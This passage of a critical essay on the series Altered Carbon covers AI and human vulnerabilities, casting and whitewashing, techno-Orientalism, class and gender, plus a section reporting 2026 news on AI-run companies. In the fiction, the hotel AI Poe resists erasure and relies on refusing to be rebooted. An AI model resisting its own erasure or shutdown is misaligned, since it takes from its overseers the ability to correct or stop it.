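Humans and AIs in the series face many of the same dangers because both exist as data. Fernández Menicucci adds that both can go insane under torture and can recover through treatment in a virtual world.

| Danger | Human minds | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | The Rawling virus killed the Envoys, and Kovacs uses it to destroy Kawahara's clones. | Poe gives the same virus to another hotel AI. |
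| Loss of memory | Quellcrist loses her memories and later regains them. | Poe loses his when he reboots. |
| Outside control | An Elder takes over Quellcrist through her stack. | The younger Kovacs takes over Dig with a root password. |
| Erasure | The Protectorate orders the erasure of one of the two Kovacses. | Kovacs urges Poe to reboot. |

The humans are better protected than Dig. The younger Kovacs can override her and extract the information he wants by using her root password, which gives its user complete control of a computer system. Interrogators in the first season resort to virtual torture to get secrets out of a human prisoner, and Quellcrist had trained Kovacs to endure it. Training would not help Dig, because a root password works whether or not she wants to obey. When she later discovers that somebody is tracking her, she shuts herself down. The Elder controls Quellcrist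 at least as thoroughly, but the Elder is an alien attacker, and Quellcrist did not build the stack to allow such control.

The characters also face erasure on unequal terms. The Protectorate at least lets the two Kovacses choose which of them will be erased, and rich humans have backups. Poe's main protection is his own refusal to be erased, which becomes less effective as his code deteriorates.

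The reboot is almost the reverse of resleeving, because Poe keeps his system and loses his memories. If identity depends on psychological continuity, the AI who returns is hardly the one who refused to reboot. Just before the reboot, Poe apparently rescues a copy of Kovacs. This could be a friend's sacrifice or a servant's last task, and after 30 years with Kovacs, Poe might not have distinguished between the two.

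### AI-run businesses in 2026

An AI agent called Luna already sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff at a shop in San Francisco, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Delaware is considering something closer to the Hendrix. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company that an AI agent would manage and that could own property, sue and be sued. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay heads Norm Ai, the firm leading the project. The company would be the legal person, and a human or corporate owner would be responsible for funding it. The Delaware General Assembly's draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would make applicants swear that they can terminate the agent. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill. Idaho, North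 Dakota and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) criticizes those laws for having no expiry date and no provision for scientific review. Hoel and Aguirre oppose both kinds of personhood for AI because they think current systems are unlikely to be conscious and fear that companies without humans would take power away from people. Whether AI systems have interests of their own remains "uncertain and contested", according to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026). The researchers tested how five models treat other AIs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support a subordinate agent that expressed distress, but they couldn't easily tell whether it did so out of concern for the agent's welfare.

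## Does body-swapping expose racism and class power, or repeat them?

Takeshi Kovacs is of Japanese and Eastern European descent, but a white actor, Joel Kinnaman, plays him for most of the first season. In the story, Bancroft has had Kovacs's mind put into the body of Elias Ryker, a white policeman. Critics still accused the series of whitewashing, which means casting white actors as characters who are not white. The Mary Sue's *What to Expect from Altered Carbon's "Asian Man in a White Body" Storyline* (2018) counted four actors in the role in the first season, three of them of Asian descent.

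| Body | Actor | How Kovacs came to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Birth body | Morgan Gao as a child, Will Yun Lee as an adult | He was born in it. |
| Later Asian sleeve | Byron Mann | He chose it, according to Kalogridis. |
| Ryker's body | Joel Kinnaman | Bancroft leased him and picked the body. |
| Enhanced sleeve in season 2 | Anthony Mackie | Axley, another rich man, bought it for him. |

### The mirror and the camera

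Kovacs narrates the novel, so readers spend the whole book inside an Asian man's head and see Ryker only when Kovacs does. The Nerds of Color's *Netflix's Altered Carbon and Asian Consciousness in White Bodies* compares this to playing a first-person shooter. The essayist, who had been angry about Kinnaman's casting in 2016, read the novel after learning that it also puts Kovacs in a white body, and found that this mattered less than how firmly Kovacs separates himself from it. Ryker's voice sounds alien to him. He gets homesick outside a restaurant that smells of miso, and he compares an enemy to a tengu, a demon from Japanese folklore. When he sees a Japanese-looking sleeve floating in a tank, he feels "exiled into Caucasian flesh, on the wrong side of the mirror".

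On screen, viewers see Kinnaman for hours. Kovacs screams at his reflection when he first wakes, but The Mary Sue points out that he never talks about the mismatch afterwards, though he does in the book. Truffaut-Wong, in *'Altered Carbon' Puts An Asian Protagonist In A White Body*, thinks the series readily lets viewers forget that he is Asian. Other characters call him Kovacs or Tak. Lee has little screen time before the seventh episode, and by then viewers have long identified Kovacs with Kinnaman. The early episodes also present Kinnaman, nearly naked and flatteringly lit, as the body to desire, which she links to the stereotype that Asian men are unattractive. Kinnaman even speaks the voiceover, which is supposed to be Kovacs's own thoughts.

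Unlike some critics, Violet Allen, in Lightspeed's *Media Review* (2018), found that the flashbacks kept Kovacs's Asian identity constantly in view. She was still uneasy, because the series gave one more Asian role to a white actor when Asian actors had few roles to compete for.

### Kalogridis and Kinnaman reply

Kalogridis never denied the problem. She had worked on an early version of *Ghost in the Shell*, which eventually cast Scarlett Johansson as its Japanese heroine, and she told Gizmodo Australia that the decision to make the character white broke her heart. She thought her own case was different because Morgan had written the white body into the plot, so she kept it and built up Kovacs's past. Taylor-Foster's *Is it Fair To Say 'Altered Carbon' is Guilty of Whitewashing?* quotes an interview in which she describes turning three or four sentences of the book into whole episodes or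 parts of episodes, with Asian actors in the lead. She told Bucksbaum, in *'Altered Carbon's Showrunner Heard Your Whitewashing Concerns*, that she had "attempted to mitigate" the problem and that others would have to judge whether she had succeeded.

Kinnaman more bluntly called the criticism "a little bit lazy". He said that whitewashing is when a white person plays an Asian character, whereas the series, like the book, puts an Asian character into a white body. He is right about the plot, as Truffaut-Wong says, but a white actor is still playing an Asian character, so the series meets Kinnaman's own definition of whitewashing.

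Kalogridis changed so much else in the novel, from Kovacs's family to the history of the Envoys, that fidelity is a weak defence for keeping Ryker white. Lizzie Elliot is blonde in the novel, and Gizmodo Australia notes that Black actors play her and her father in the series. Kalogridis could have changed Ryker too. The Nerds of Color argues that nothing in the plot requires him to be white, because the story takes place in an ethnically mixed San Francisco and Kovacs would feel just as estranged from an Asian stranger's face. The plot does need Ryker to be Ortega's lover, but her lover could be Asian.

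However, an Asian Ryker would remove Kovacs's exile into a white body, one of the few places where the novel deals directly with race. Truffaut-Wong suggests another solution, in which Lee plays the lead throughout and viewers occasionally glimpse the white body in a reflection, as in shows such as *Charmed*. This would keep the racial exile but weaken Ortega's side of the story, because the audience would no longer see her lover's face on another man. Her other suggestion, giving the voiceover to Lee, would have almost no drawbacks and would be closer to the novel, in which Kovacs does not recognize Ryker's voice as his own. The voiceover is therefore the hardest choice to defend, and The Mary Sue calls it perhaps the show's biggest missed opportunity.

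Something similar happened with the acting. Kinnaman told Gizmodo Australia that Lee and Mann came to him for mannerisms they could copy. Actors who share a character need some common habits, and Kinnaman had the most scenes. But in the story, the habits would have started in the body Lee plays, so Kinnaman could just as well have copied Lee.

Morgan had pictured a white star long before Netflix was involved. In the interview that Penguin Random House published with *Broken Angels*, when Warner Brothers held the film rights, he said he had no strong preference about who should play Kovacs, but had always imagined "the body that he happens to be wearing" as a blunt instrument, like Lee Marvin in *Point Blank* or perhaps Burt Lancaster. For a modern film he suggested Robert De Niro, Willem Dafoe and several other battered-looking white actors. This supports Kalogridis's claim that she was following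 the book. It also shows how easily casting Kovacs turns into casting Ryker, since Morgan distinguished the man from the body but named actors only for the body.

Kalogridis also said that Kovacs chooses Asian bodies whenever he has a choice. Truffaut-Wong replied that the series never shows him choosing one. Several critics hoped that an Asian actor would take over in the second season, but Anthony Mackie, who is Black, became the lead. Lee returned as the younger copy sent to hunt Kovacs. This casting doesn't contradict Kalogridis, since Axley picked the new sleeve. It also roughly follows the books. A commenter on The Nerds of Color pointed out that Kovacs has a body of African descent in the second novel and an Asian one for most of the third. Netflix cancelled the series before it got that far.

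### A white lead in an Asian-looking city

The dispute over Kinnaman is part of an older argument about cyberpunk. *Technologizing Orientalism*, the introduction to a 2015 collection edited by David Roh, Betsy Huang and Greta Niu, defines techno-Orientalism as imagining Asia and Asians in "hypo- or hypertechnological terms", meaning with far too little technology or far too much. Its examples include *Neuromancer* and *Blade Runner*. The Imaginary Worlds podcast episode *Asian Futures Without Asians* describes the scene in *Blade Runner* where Harrison Ford eats noodles in a dark, crowded, neon-lit street, and names *Altered Carbon* among the works that have repeated it. The usual complaint about such scenes is that they use Asia as a backdrop for a non-Asian hero.

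In principle, Kovacs answers that complaint because Japanese companies and Slavic settlers colonized his planet, and ramen and miso remind him of home. But with Kinnaman in the role, viewers still see a white man in an Asian-looking future, however the script describes his mind. The Nerds of Color warned in 2016 about how it would look for a white man to wax poetic about all things Japanese. The series avoids some of that awkwardness by leaving out many of Kovacs's Japanese references, but this also removes evidence of who he is.

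The novel shows some of the same habit. Morgan described the Envoys' conditioning to Penguin Random House as a system of "Zen acceptance", which turns a Buddhist practice into military equipment. That is close to the definition, although Morgan presents it as something the Protectorate did rather than as a fact about Asians. One commenter on the casting essay thought it exaggerated how Japanese Kovacs is, since he comes from a mixed culture centuries from now and has never been to Earth. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to treating him as simply white.

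*Techno-Orientalism 2.0* (Roh, 2025), the sequel to the 2015 collection, includes a chapter by Charles M. Tung on "transracial transfer" in *Westworld* and *Altered Carbon*.

### Ortega's grandmother and the rich

If anyone can have any body, we might expect race to stop mattering. Fernández Menicucci argues that in the series, race, gender, age and sexual orientation no longer decide who is pushed to the margins, and that Kalogridis reduces them all to a single division between the powerful and the powerless. Pacific Standard's *Welcome to the Post-Racial Future. It's Still Pretty Racist* disagrees, noting that although the series looks post-racial at first, most of the Meths on screen are white.

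A scene with Ortega's grandmother matters to both readings. Ortega brings her back from the dead for a family visit in the body of a man covered in tattoos and piercings. Her relatives comment on her change of sex but hardly mention that she is now white. Perhaps nobody in this future notices race any more, or perhaps the writers found a grandmother in a man's body funny and did not think about race. The scene fits either explanation, so it is poor evidence that racism has ended. It is somewhat better evidence that people still notice gender, though she does not lose standing in the family.

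Pacific Standard finds stronger signs of prejudice in how the Meths treat two Black women. They despise Bancroft's lawyer, who wants to join them, and Miriam Bancroft nearly destroys Lizzie Elliot. Their contempt for the lawyer could be mere snobbery towards a newcomer. The attack on Lizzie is harder to explain without race, because the people who made the series had race in mind. Kristin Lehman, who plays Miriam, told Gizmodo Australia that the scene was painful because it required her to represent "white entitlement". She began to cry as she explained this. Pacific Standard thinks the series shows the persistence of racism "almost despite itself", but at least in this scene the cast knew what they were showing.

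The essay's last piece of evidence is Bancroft, who is rich enough to have any body and "chooses to be a middle-aged white guy". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bancroft lives in clones of himself. He has probably kept the face he was born with, as a rich man of any race might.

A more troubling explanation for why the Meths are mostly white does not require anyone in the future to be racist. Morgan told Penguin Random House that once sleeving exists, death "ceases to be the great leveller" and becomes something unpleasant that the wealthy can avoid. Bancroft is 357, and Bucksbaum places the story a little over 300 years from now, so Bancroft probably grew up in roughly our own century. If white people held most of the great fortunes when stacks arrived, and the owners never died, the same white people would still hold them, even if every later generation were free of prejudice.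 Fernández Menicucci could then be right that race no longer decides who rises, and Pacific Standard could be right that the rich are still white. She comes close to this explanation when she warns, following the philosopher Francesca Ferrando, that a "fit-for-all" idea of the human ignores history.

### Who gets a body

Morgan says that inventing a technology made him ask who controls it, who benefits and who suffers. In the series, that depends mainly on the supply of bodies. Fernández Menicucci explains that there are far fewer spare bodies than people who need one, and those who cannot pay for a clone must take whatever bodies convicts have left behind. Most of the dead wait in storage, many of them forever. This is harsher than the novel, where most people can afford at least one new body. Lightspeed's reviewer had found the Neo-Catholics' refusal of resleeving a bit silly, but thought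 it less so once she realized that most people would end up in storage anyway. She reads resleeving chiefly as a metaphor for how the rich exploit the bodies of the poor.

Kovacs is the clearest example. In *Takeshi Kovacs*, Carrasco-Carrasco collects the names other characters give him, including "hired gun", "an expensive toy" and "the purchased". She compares him with the action heroes of Arnold Schwarzenegger and Sylvester Stallone, whose muscles stood for power. Kovacs's muscles give him no such power, because a rich man has paid for them and can take them back. His captors torture him to death over and over in a virtual clinic, and crowds watch him fight for entertainment in both seasons. At the end of the first season, he buys Ryker's body back for Ortega. The act is generous, but Carrasco-Carrasco points out that it also supports the trade in bodies, since the only way to free a body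 is to pay for it.

Truffaut-Wong objects that a rich white man hand-picks a white body for Kovacs, as if it were worth more than an Asian one. Ryker's loss of that body complicates the complaint that the series values white bodies most. Being white has not protected him from people with more money, and he gains nothing from the high price of a body he has lost.

The second season makes it much harder than the first to read the trade in bodies as a story about class alone. Axley buys Kovacs, now played by Mackie, a Black man's body with magnetized hands and rapid healing. Carrasco-Carrasco discusses the purchase mainly in terms of class and masculinity, but it will also remind many viewers of slavery, in which owners bought Black people for their strength.

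Quellcrist wants to limit everyone's life to a hundred years, so that the rich would die like everyone else and the oldest fortunes would eventually break up. Fernández Menicucci objects that rich and poor would still live those hundred years differently. She adds that some of Bancroft's children are already corrupt in their early twenties, long before the limit would affect them. If so, the Meths' cruelty comes more from having too much power than from living too long, and the revolution in the series is directed at the wrong cause.

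### Men, women and other bodies

Kalogridis told Nichols, in *Carbon Trading*, that she was drawn to the novel's portrayal of women being abused and "serially deprived of their rights", and that she wrote the episodes out of rage. She made Lizzie, who barely appears in the book, into an "avenging angel". Several critics thought the series also made entertainment of what it condemned. Lightspeed's reviewer accepts that violence against prostitutes fits a story about exploitation, but senses a prurient interest in it. She also notes that the first thing Kovacs wants to do in this astonishing future is visit a strip club, and that characters compare AI hotels to possessive ex-girlfriends. Carrasco-Carrasco similarly observes that even women in positions of power often become victims of sexualized violence.

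Resleeving lets people change sex by changing bodies, but the writers mostly don't explore what this means for gender. This is odd, given that their hero screams at his own reflection. When Vernon Elliot's wife comes back in a man's body, the writers pay much more attention to her family's feelings than to her own. Carrasco-Carrasco says that the series raises gender dysphoria, distress at living in a body that doesn't match one's gender, without properly exploring it.

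One change that does push against convention is Miriam Bancroft's body, which is barely out of its teens in the novel but middle-aged in the series. Kalogridis told Nichols she did this deliberately, because people who could live for centuries would not necessarily want to look young, and a society that venerates age might find signs of experience attractive.

Resnick (2018), in *Speculative Sci-Fi and Trans-Human Body Politics in Altered Carbon (Kind Of)*, wanted much more of this. He asks why we admire a prosthetic limb on a wounded soldier but find it disturbing when a healthy person wants one, and why artificial limbs should have to look human. In his view, the series uses a technology that could overturn our ideas about bodies to extend those ideas instead. The shortage of bodies explains some of this, since people who depend on convicts' bodies cannot be choosy, but it does not explain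 why the rich, who could order almost any body, mostly order copies of their own. The most heavily altered body that Kovacs wears, which Axley bought, even contains wolf genes, but it still looks like a muscular man, and its alterations are meant to make him a better fighter.
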